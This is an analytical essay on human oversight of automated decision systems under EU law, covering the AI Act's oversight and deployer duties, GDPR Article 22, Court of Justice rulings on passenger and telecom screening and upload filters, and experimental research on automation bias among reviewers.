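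Article 14 partly resembles human command because it lets the overseer decide not to use a system in a particular situation, a power that the expert group included in its definition of the term. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 73*, a copy of the Act's explanation of the article, adds built-in limits that the system cannot override and mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". Catelijne Muller used almost the same words in 2017 about society's choice to use AI at all, but the recital applies them only to intervening in a system that is already running. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, nevertheless names human command as one way to carry out oversight.

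### Two people for a biometric match

The Act adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by features such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a football club has permission to compare faces at the gate with photographs of banned fans, two qualified members of staff must separately confirm a match before the club turns anyone away because of it.

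According to the recital, the two people who check a match may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and an automatic log of their checks can be enough. These terms keep the delay short, but they also allow a second check that adds little, for example if the second person can see that a senior colleague has already confirmed the match.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. So two people may check a fan's match at the gate while only one checks a suspect's, although a wrong match could harm the suspect far more. Article 26 separately restricts how police may compare recorded footage with a database. They may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output, and for a targeted search they generally need authorisation from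 a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest.

### What the deployer owes

The provider cannot choose the bank's staff or set their hours. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must choose overseers who are competent, trained and authorised to act, and who have "the necessary support". An officer with two hundred files to clear before five o'clock can best argue from that last phrase, since time is surely a form of support. However, the article does not limit workload, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources.

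The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. This duty comes closer to human command than anything in Article 14, because it concerns whether the organisation continues to use the system. Banks fulfil the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of EU financial services law. Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first use.

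Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Any deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it is using the system. Applicants who know about the software can more easily ask for human review under the GDPR.

The European Commission's *Article 86* also gives a person the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III (other than critical infrastructure) and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be solely automated.

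That helps the woman if her bank only weighs the score, a case that Article 22 may not cover. She could learn that an unpaid debt counted against her and reply that the debt isn't hers, although Article 86 gives her no right to have the refusal reconsidered. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, points out that the right is also a fallback, which matters only where the GDPR does not already entitle her to an explanation.

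### A recruitment system that passes one test and fails the other

Baum and Laux argue that oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act is always corrective. The overseer is a "switch" outside the decision-making process, prepared and able to reduce risk substantially. The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require a constitutive role, in which the overseer is a "gate" through which every decision passes. A recruitment system can satisfy either article without satisfying the other.

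Suppose an employer receives 600 applications for twelve jobs. Software scores each CV and, a day later, emails a rejection to everyone below 60 points. A personnel officer who knows the software's common errors supervises it. She reads twenty of the pending rejections and checks whether the software rejects some groups more often than others. She can reverse any result or stop the emails, but the rejections go out unless she acts. If the supplier designed the software to let her do all this, the system probably meets Article 14.

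The hiring process fails Article 22 of the GDPR because nobody influenced the result for most of the rejected applicants, and with only 600 applications the employer can hardly claim that automation was necessary. Laux and Ruschemeier reach the same conclusion from the SCHUFA judgment, that an organisation can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make what the GDPR counts as an automated decision.

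Now suppose the officer reads all 600 CVs, telephones the doubtful candidates and invites many whom the software scored low. She has real influence over the outcome, so Article 22 probably does not apply. But the supplier has never disclosed how the score works or whom it tends to mark down, and she cannot find out from the screen, so the system fails Article 14 however conscientious she is. She may never notice that it deducts points for gaps in a CV and so ranks many mothers lower.

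Baum and Laux conclude that well-organised supervision may protect people better than the human involvement that Article 22 appears to require. This is plausible for the mothers, because the harm is a pattern. It is less plausible for an applicant whose CV the software misread and who was not among the twenty. By contrasting a person's presence with her effectiveness, Baum and Laux also make Article 22 look weaker than it is, because regulators and courts already disregard human involvement that has no real influence. The remaining difference is that Article 22 concerns a single decision, while Article 14 concerns whether people can supervise the system that produces many decisions.

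The two-person rule does not fit Baum and Laux's account, which places oversight outside the decision. Two people must confirm a face match before anyone acts on it, so their confirmation is part of the decision, yet the recital calls their task "enhanced human oversight". This does not refute Baum and Laux's taxonomy, which is meant to clarify how systems work rather than interpret the Act, but a lawyer should not assume that oversight under Article 14 always takes place outside the decision.

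The same person can hold both roles, as often happens in small firms. Baum and Laux warn that someone who helps run a process may lose the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest that someone else review the overall results, or that the software show the officer where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

### A bias that the law names but can hardly prove

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, although overseers can also make the opposite mistake of distrusting good advice from a machine.

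The Act assigns responsibility for automation bias awkwardly. Tiredness, workload, training and screen design all contribute to it. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, and the deployer controls most of the other factors, but the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer's duty to choose competent and trained overseers should also cover this bias. This reading is sensible, though Article 26 does not state this.

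The duty also appears weak as worded, since the overseer need only "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system. A provider might display a warning next to each score and consider the duty met. Laux and Ruschemeier reply that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so the measures have to make over-reliance less likely. But if a provider designs its software to encourage overseers to disagree, some will overrule correct results. A loan officer who wants to show independence could, for example, refuse a loan to a reliable borrower.

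Proof is even harder, because a single refusal rarely shows whether the officer deferred to the score. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will have to rely on experts who examine working conditions. An expert could find from the time stamps, for example, that the officer spent eleven seconds on each refusal.

Even then, the expert may not know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example in which the provider treats a system as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such thresholds. An overseer who accepts the result may be deferring to the system or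 making a defensible judgement.

### Checklist or experiment

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways an inspector can check whether human oversight works. One is a checklist, with which an auditor confirms that a stop button exists and that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. This takes little effort, but a bank could tick every box even if its officers never overrule a score.

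In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice and correct bad outputs. The bank could mix twenty false scores into four hundred files and count how many its officers catch. Because the testers know which scores are false, they can tell an officer who agrees with the software for good reason from one who agrees with everything. But experiments need specialists, and the results may not apply to another office. Nobody has settled whether a bank should repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. Planting errors also does not help with fairness, because people disagree about what counts as an error there.

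Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. For systems that refuse people loans or benefits, I would require an experiment unless there is a good reason to skip it, because a checklist seldom raises doubts about what it omits.

Harmonised standards could settle some of this. They are technical specifications from the European standards bodies, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by the time of that update. The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, which also covers logging and transparency, was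 still in development. Laux and Ruschemeier want the eventual standard to refer to the latest research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep up with it.

### What applies, and when

The late standards are one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules were due to apply. The Commission had wanted the new start date to depend on when standards and other support were ready. The final text sets fixed dates instead, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules will therefore apply on those dates even if the oversight standard is not ready.

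The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which leads to the following timetable.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices and the duty to promote AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including Article 86 on its wording |
| 2 December 2027 | Classification, Article 14 and Article 26 for stand-alone systems in Annex III |
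| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI embedded in products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the EU has only postponed the problem. The sixteen-month delay leaves the people whom such systems assess with less protection. Until December 2027, the Act does not require the bank's supplier to make its software easy to supervise, or the bank to appoint a competent overseer. The only rule already in force that touches on an overseer's training is the literacy duty in Article 4, which was weakened by the regulation that introduced the delay. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level.

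The gap will last beyond 2027 for some systems. If a private organisation's system was on the market before the start date, the high-risk rules apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that buys scoring software in November 2027 and does not change its design could use it for years without an overseer under Article 26. Postponing the start date has also given systems more time to qualify for this exemption.

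The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, a copy from before the amendment, gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026, which the amendment did not change. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not yet apply. The exemption for older systems also suggests that the right is not yet enforceable. For now, the woman would do better to rely on the GDPR.

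### Human review on online platforms

Three other EU laws require human involvement in decisions by platforms. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act of 2022, most online platforms must let users complain about removed posts and suspended accounts. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, which may not be solely automated. Article 17 of the Copyright Directive of 2019 requires human review when an uploader complains that a large sharing platform has blocked or removed a video. In both cases, software can act first, and a person becomes involved only if the user objects.

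The Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, is stricter. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. Workers can also obtain an explanation of automated decisions and request a review of serious ones, and the platform must reply to that request within two weeks. If Uber's software flagged a driver for suspected fraud, a person would have to decide whether to close his account, and the driver could then request a review.

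The directive also requires supervision of the whole system. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, and they must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If they find discrimination, they may have to change the system or stop using it. Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues saw the proposed directive as a step towards democratic involvement in such decisions (*A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making*, 2023). Overseers must have the authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for using it. The European Economic and Social Committee had asked for that protection in its 2021 opinion on the AI Act, but Article 26 of the Act does not provide it.

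## What has the Court of Justice required under the Charter?

The Charter ranks above the GDPR and the AI Act, so the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) can annul a law that violates the Charter or read limits into it that the legislature did not write. In four rulings between 2017 and 2022, the Court applied the Charter to rules under which software screens air passengers, phone users or uploaded videos. In each ruling, it looked for more than human review of the software's results.

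### Canadian passenger data

When somebody books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR) with the passenger's name, route, payment details, baggage and contact data. In 2014 the EU and Canada signed an agreement under which airlines would send these records to Canada, where software would look for possible terrorists and serious criminals before the plane landed. The European Parliament asked the Court whether the agreement was compatible with the Charter. In Opinion 1/15, the CJEU (2017) answered that the agreement was not compatible in its existing form.

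The agreement already required human involvement in decisions that significantly harmed a passenger, which Canada had promised not to base solely on automated processing. The Court required further safeguards because software that applies general models to unverified data makes mistakes, and because the models and databases used determine how intrusive the processing is. The models had to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and had to identify people under reasonable suspicion. The databases had to be reliable, up to date and limited to those Canada uses against terrorism and serious transnational crime. The EU and Canada also had to check the models and databases in their joint reviews of the agreement, using statistics and international research.

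The Court still required a person to re-examine every positive result before Canada took any measure against the passenger. But even careful review of each file could not meet the Court's other requirements.

### French phone data

In *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18, October 2020), the Court examined a French law that let the government order telecom operators to use software to search all their customers' traffic and location data for patterns that might reveal a terrorist threat. These data show who contacted whom, when and from where.

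The Court allowed this only while a state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. A court or independent body must be able to review, with binding effect, whether such a threat exists. The Court repeated the requirements for models that it had set in Opinion 1/15 and added that models may not be based solely on sensitive characteristics such as religion. A person must re-examine each hit before the authorities act on it, for example by collecting that customer's data in real time. The authorities must also notify any customer they have identified, once doing so no longer endangers their work.

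The condition about the threat determines whether the software may run at all. This resembles the "if" in Catelijne Muller's "if, when and how", although the Court does not mention human command.

### Upload filters

*Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19) concerned Article 17 of the Copyright Directive, which in practice makes large sharing platforms filter what users upload. A filter can wrongly classify a lawful parody as a pirated film. Poland therefore asked the Court to annul the filtering duties, arguing that they breached freedom of expression under Article 11 of the Charter.

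In April 2022 the CJEU dismissed the case, but it relied on six safeguards to do so:

1. Platforms may not block lawful content on upload, which rules out filters that cannot adequately tell lawful from unlawful material.
2. Users can rely on exceptions such as quotation and parody, and platforms must tell them so.
3. Platforms answer for a work only if the rightholder has given them the relevant and necessary information.
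4. The law may not oblige platforms to block material if they would have to make an independent assessment to find it unlawful.
5. Users can complain, obtain human review and go to court.
6. The Commission must bring platforms, rightholders and users' organisations together to discuss good practice.

Human review is only part of the fifth safeguard, and it comes after the software has acted. If a filter blocks a satirist's clip two days before an election, she may not win her complaint until a week after the vote, so she depends more on the limits on what a filter may block.

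The Court also wrote that the need for safeguards is "all the greater where the interference stems from an automated process". It had said much the same in *La Quadrature du Net*. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) treats this as the Court's consistent position.

### The EU's own passenger screening

The Court set out its most detailed conditions in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), which concerned the EU's 2016 Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive. The directive requires airlines to send the records of everyone who flies into or out of the EU to a passenger information unit in the member state concerned. Member states may also apply it to flights within the EU. A Belgian human rights association challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and the Belgian Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice whether the directive itself was valid.

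Software first screens each record against databases, or against criteria that describe suspicious travel, and reports a "hit" if it finds a match. Staff at the unit then examine each hit and pass it to the police or another competent authority only if they confirm it.

In June 2022 the CJEU described this as a surveillance regime that is "continuous, untargeted and systematic". It upheld the directive, but only by reading it so narrowly that one commentary on the judgment is titled *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. For example, a state that faces no genuine terrorist threat may no longer screen every flight within the EU. It must choose particular routes, travel patterns or airports for which it has specific indications that justify screening, and review that choice regularly.

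### Six hundred flagged passengers

According to Commission figures cited in the judgment, reviewers found that the software was wrong about at least five of every six people it flagged in 2018 and 2019. At that rate, if reviewers spent ten minutes on each of 600 flagged passengers, they would work 100 hours and find that at least 500 of the matches were wrong.

The table shows what happens to these 600 people if reviewers catch fewer of the wrong hits, assuming that exactly 500 hits are wrong and that reviewers confirm all 100 correct ones.

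| Wrong hits that reviewers catch | Wrongly flagged people passed on | Total passed on | Share of those passed on who were wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 100 | None |
| Nine in ten | 50 | 150 | One in three |
| Six in ten | 200 | 300 | Two in three |
| None | 500 | 600 | Five in six |

The Commission's figures cannot show which row is closest to reality, because they come from the reviewers' decisions. A hit counts as wrong if a reviewer rejected it. The software was therefore wrong more often than the figures indicate if reviewers confirmed some hits by mistake, and slightly less often if they cleared a real trafficker. The figures also leave out criminals whom the software never flagged.

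The CJEU accepted this error rate. It reasoned that the errors limited the system's usefulness but did not make it unsuitable, since the software had already helped identify some dangerous passengers. It added that suitability "essentially depends" on whether the human check works properly. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) objects that the Court tolerated five false hits in six because of manual review. The objection has force because the Court cited no figure for the errors reviewers miss.

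### Conditions on people

A member of the unit's staff must review each hit individually. Under the judgment, the reviewer must not pass a hit on unless it supports a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or of serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel. The reviewer must also not pass it on if there is reason to believe the result is discriminatory.

The CJEU requires member states to give reviewers clear and precise rules for these judgements. The unit must set objective review criteria, so that two officers would treat the same file alike, and must have enough staff and equipment. If the software and the reviewer disagree, the police must prefer the reviewer's result.

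Other people must be able to check the reviewer's reasons. The unit has to document its processing, including the individual reviews, and its data protection officer and the national supervisory authority monitor whether the processing is lawful. A passenger who suffers an adverse decision must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to sue, though the authorities may keep the criteria themselves secret at that stage. Once the case is in court, the judge and, unless state security is at stake, the passenger must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program works.

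The Court was stricter about independence when police later request a passenger's stored record. Except in urgent cases, a court or an independent authority must first approve the request. The passenger information unit cannot approve it because it is too close to the police. Yet the same unit reviews its own hits, and some of its staff may be on secondment from the police. The Court seems to rely on written criteria and later checks to ensure that the unit reviews those hits properly.

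### Conditions on the algorithm

Because the directive uses the term "pre-determined" criteria, the CJEU concluded that a unit may not use self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Apart from the wording, the court reasoned that if nobody can find out why a program flagged a passenger, the reviewer has nothing to examine, and the passenger may be unable to challenge a discriminatory result in court. That could deprive the passenger of the effective remedy that Article 47 of the Charter guarantees.

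Verfassungsblog (2023) says that the exact scope of this ban is debatable but that the Court undoubtedly requires meaningful human involvement. A system that adjusts its own weights every night is clearly unlawful. The harder case is a model that the unit trains once on past cases, has its staff approve and then leaves unchanged until the next yearly review. Its criteria are fixed, so the ban as worded does not seem to cover it. But if the model is a neural network whose hits the staff cannot explain, the Court's concern about remedies applies in full, because the unit would struggle to tell passengers how the model works or to let a judge examine it.

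The Court also held that the criteria may not rest on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or health. A neutrally worded criterion is also unlawful if it puts people with such a characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Criteria may describe how people prepare for and make their journeys, and they must take into account exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances. For instance, a ticket bought with cash two hours before departure might count against a passenger, while a regular weekly commute might count in the passenger's favour. The unit must review the criteria regularly and use its experience to reduce false hits, a task that someone reviewing one file at a time could hardly do.

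### Conditions on data

The directive lets units compare passenger records with "relevant databases" but does not list them. Read loosely, this could include intelligence files or private companies' records, and a unit could build a detailed profile of someone merely because they planned to fly. The CJEU therefore allowed only databases on persons or objects that are sought or under alert, such as lists of wanted people and stolen passports. Units may use them only against terrorism and serious crime linked to air travel. The rules for entering someone in such a database must be objective and non-discriminatory.

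The Court also limited what passenger records may contain. A heading for "general remarks" would have let airline staff send almost anything, so the Court confined it to the details that the directive lists about unaccompanied children. Information on frequent flyers covers a passenger's status and membership number, but not the purchases that earned the status. States may not keep everybody's records for five years, and after six months they need objective evidence that a particular passenger may present a risk to keep that passenger's records.

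EDRi doubts that any police database is free of discrimination. If police stop young men from one district more often than they stop others, more of those men will end up under alert, even if each entry follows the rules. The Court's condition is hard to enforce against such a pattern unless somebody compares entries across groups.

These conditions have been slow to take effect. In March 2025, nearly three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) still had to advise governments on how to follow it, in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025). Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, reported in *EDPB adopts statement on the implementation of the PNR directive* (2025) that the Board saw an urgent need to amend national laws.

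### Do the conditions apply to welfare, credit and hiring?

On a narrow reading, *Ligue des droits humains* is about mass screening by the state. The Court stressed that the system covers every passenger without prior suspicion, and it took several limits from the wording of one directive. A bank that scores a loan applicant is in a different position because the applicant approached the bank, and the Charter binds the bank mostly through other legislation.

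On a broad reading, the principles the Court applied to the directive hold for automated processing in general. The Copyright Directive case supports this view, because it concerned filters run by private platforms and the right to freedom of expression. Kuşkonmaz (2023) expected the passenger judgment to start a new phase in the debate about automated analysis of personal data. Popescu Ljungholm (2026), in *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making*, goes further and judges welfare, credit and border systems against the Charter. In her view, both the GDPR and the AI Act are legally deficient to the extent that they fall short of it.

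Which reading is right may depend on the condition, since each has one basis in the directive and another in the Charter.

| Condition | Basis in the PNR Directive | Argument that could apply elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews each hit | Article 6(5) and (6) | Automated results contain many errors, and new technology calls for stronger protection of rights |
| No self-learning criteria | The word "pre-determined" in Article 6(3)(b) | An opaque system can defeat the right to an effective remedy |
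| Only databases of wanted or alerted persons and objects | The examples given in Article 6(3)(a) | A vague permission to combine records can lead to disproportionate profiling |

Welfare screening is the strongest candidate for extending the Court's reasoning on passenger screening. A fraud score for all claimants, like the one the Dutch SyRI system was built to support, also examines people without prior suspicion, and few of them can afford to avoid it by giving up their benefits. A state that authorises such scoring under the GDPR is generally implementing EU law, so the Charter applies. The Court might be stricter with welfare screening, because it held that only the fight against serious crime can justify an interference as serious as passenger screening. Catching somebody who failed to report a few weeks of part-time work would not meet that standard, so the welfare agency would have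 to show that its scoring intrudes less, perhaps because it uses only records that claimants supplied.

The specific bans are unlikely to carry over to credit and hiring. Article 15 of the AI Act contains rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, so the legislature evidently did not regard self-learning as unlawful in itself. But the Court must interpret the GDPR in line with the Charter, and in doing so it has applied some of the same demands to private companies, such as the call for sound statistical methods in SCHUFA.

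In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, from February 2025, the Court similarly required reasons that people can check. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract for about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Popescu Ljungholm notes that trade secrecy is not a blanket defence. She also points out that such rulings help only after the harm has occurred, and only people with the resources and stamina to go to court.

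In a 2024 judgment on a French authority that pursues illegal file-sharing (C-470/21), the Court again required both a human check and checks on the system. In some cases the authority needs approval before it can link a person's identity to the files she shared. The Court held that software alone may not give this approval, because a natural person has to weigh the file-sharer's privacy against the needs of the investigation. It also required an independent body to regularly test the authority's data processing system, including how reliably it detects offences.

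### Necessary but not sufficient

When the state screens people for suspicion, the Court has always required human review but has never accepted it as sufficient on its own. In *Ligue des droits humains*, it held that a passenger information unit must design its criteria to flag as few innocent people as possible and must also have a person review every hit, so neither safeguard can replace the other.

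The Court made the system's suitability depend on the human check, but suitability is only one part of the proportionality test. The Court dealt with the limits on criteria and databases under necessity, which a law must also satisfy.

The Court's remark about suitability is more dangerous than helpful to governments, because it makes the system's legality depend on how well reviewers perform. If reviewers confirm nearly every hit, as in the last row of the table on the 600 passengers, it is hard to see how software that is wrong five times out of six could be suitable under the Court's reasoning.

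## Do human reviewers catch automated errors?

Reviewers catch some automated errors, miss many and add new ones by overturning correct results. In most experiments, wrong advice from software leads people towards wrong answers, and good advice helps them less than it could. Staff did better in a field trial in child protection, apparently because they had information the software lacked.

### When review reduces errors

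Suppose a bank's software decides 10,000 loan applications and gets 5% of them wrong. A loan officer reviews every decision and corrects 40% of the software's errors, but she also overturns 2% of its correct decisions. She therefore fixes 200 of the 500 wrong decisions and reverses 190 of the 9,500 correct ones. The bank ends up with 490 wrong decisions, only ten fewer than without her review.

In general, let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct results that she wrongly overturns. The final error rate is then

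e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors she adds. Review reduces errors only if she corrects more than she adds, that is, if e·c is greater than (1 − e)·f. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| None (e = 5%, c = 40%, f = 2%) | 500 | 490 |
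| She corrects 60% of errors | 500 | 390 |
| She overturns 1% of correct decisions | 500 | 395 |
| She overturns 3% of correct decisions | 500 | 585 |
| The software errs in 20% of cases | 2,000 | 1,360 |
| The software errs in 1% of cases | 100 | 258 |

The same officer prevents 640 errors when the software is wrong in one case out of five, but more than doubles the number of errors when it is wrong in one case out of a hundred. With more accurate software, she has fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions that she could overturn by mistake. A bank that improves its scoring therefore also needs an officer who leaves correct decisions unchanged.

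If she overturned decisions at random, c would equal f, and she would help only if the software was wrong more than half the time. This was true of passenger screening, where at least five of every six hits were wrong. If reviewers tossed a coin for each of 600 flagged passengers, they would on average clear 250 of the 500 innocent people and 50 of the 100 who deserved a closer look. Errors would fall from 500 to 300.

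That would hardly count as a proper review, and the example shows a weakness in the formula. It counts every error alike, even though missing a trafficker and questioning an innocent traveller are different harms. The total also does not show who bears the errors. In the loan example, 200 applicants gain from the review, but 190 others get a wrong decision where the software would have been right. If most of those 190 belong to one ethnic minority, the review makes the bank's decisions more discriminatory even though it reduces the total number of errors.

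### Biased advice in hiring and lending

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system. The researchers first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants, adding up numbers against the clock and deciding how much of a loan to pay back. They then used the results to train two kinds of model. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality, while the "generic" models used both and favoured men and Germans.

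Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made twelve choices between two applicants. Some had the fair software, some had the generic software, and some had no software. They earned more if the applicant they chose did well. The researchers told those with the generic software that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning had no visible effect. Professionals followed the generic software as often as the fair one and rated the two as equally fair. With the generic software, they chose Italian applicants less often. The effect on women is less clear. Professionals without software had favoured women. The report's summary says the generic software introduced a bias against women, but its main analysis says the software reduced the preference for women and reversed it only among male professionals.

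The professionals often went against the software. Even when it graded one applicant far above the other, they chose the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software even when it would do better. This reluctance cost the professionals money. Bankers with the generic software got back about 110 points on a loan of 100, but would have got 120 by following every recommendation. With the fair software, they got 107 but would have got 115.

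The professionals ignored much of the useful advice and still absorbed some of the bias. One reason may be that they had little to add to the software's recommendations. Without software, their choices were no better than random selection, whereas a real loan officer has payslips and can telephone the applicant. In interviews, 13 of the participants said they were better than software at judging individual cases. They also put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

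People followed biased software much more closely in an American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 online participants four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job. Two were white men, two were equally qualified Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and the fifth was unqualified. Participants favoured neither group when they had no software or when its recommendations were even-handed. When the software recommended only white candidates for a well-paid job, participants picked a white majority about 90% of the time, compared with 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates.

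When the researchers tested milder biases, modelled on those of real language models, the participants' choices did not differ significantly from the software's. Even people who called the recommendations poor changed their choices in some conditions. "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told the University of Washington (2025). Her remark overstates the participants' resistance to obvious bias, since they departed only slightly from software that recommended a single race.

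The design helps explain why adherence was so much higher than in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment. The participants were not recruiters, and because the candidates were equally qualified, following the software never meant choosing a worse one. The discrimination lay in the pattern across many recommendations, none of which was an error on its own, and each participant saw only a handful. An employer's reviewer who opens one file at a time has a similarly limited view.

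### Wrong answers from language models

Language models explain their answers fluently, which may make wrong answers harder to spot. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues tested this in *LLMs in social services* (2026) with 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits who help people apply for food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult questions about eligibility, and most saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance, so they controlled how many were wrong.

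Caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly without a chatbot, 57% with one that was right 53 to 73% of the time, and 76% with one that was right at least 96% of the time. Even the less accurate chatbot therefore helped on average. But on easy questions, which caseworkers usually got right on their own, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds.

The same caseworkers also rejected correct suggestions. On hard questions, they scored 22% without suggestions and 65% when every suggestion was correct, although they could have scored 100% by accepting them all. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "underreliance plateau". More accurate chatbots will not remove it, since it appeared at the highest levels of accuracy. These results come from caseworkers who advise applicants rather than decide claims, and who could not look anything up during the test.

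Doctors make similar mistakes. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI assessed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the ChatGPT suggestions given to one group, and that group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse.

The risk existed before language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

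| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, yet even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong.

### Whose advice people reject, and when

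An officer can over-trust software in one case and ignore it in the next. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy West Point with the general public. The rate of automation bias, defined here as following incorrect advice, was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among cadets. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, and cadets were no more likely than the public to accept it.

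In medicine, AI advice can create roughly as many mistakes as it corrects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimate across a clinically relevant threshold of 25%, correcting 29 mistakes and creating 38. Time pressure did not make such mistakes more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

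People may also show selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits what they already believe. In experiments cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to judge teachers with the help of a prediction about their performance. Participants followed a negative prediction more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference, and the experiments found no general automation bias.

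When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, the selective pattern did not appear. They suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, had recently made officials more alert to discrimination. The study is therefore weak evidence that officials follow recommendations selectively. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found a pattern closer to this among 124 Dutch police officers, who trusted recommendations more when these confirmed their own judgement.

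Selective adherence can lead to discrimination even when the software is accurate. For example, an officer might accept every low score for applicants from a poor district but double-check low scores for applicants from her own. Even if the software treats both groups alike, only applicants from her district benefit from her corrections.

The direction of the error matters too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts (working teachers in Greece, according to PsyPost) to review students' work that came with a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the correct mark if they believed AI had produced the score than if they believed a person had. In a welfare office, overly harsh results are the ones that harm claimants.

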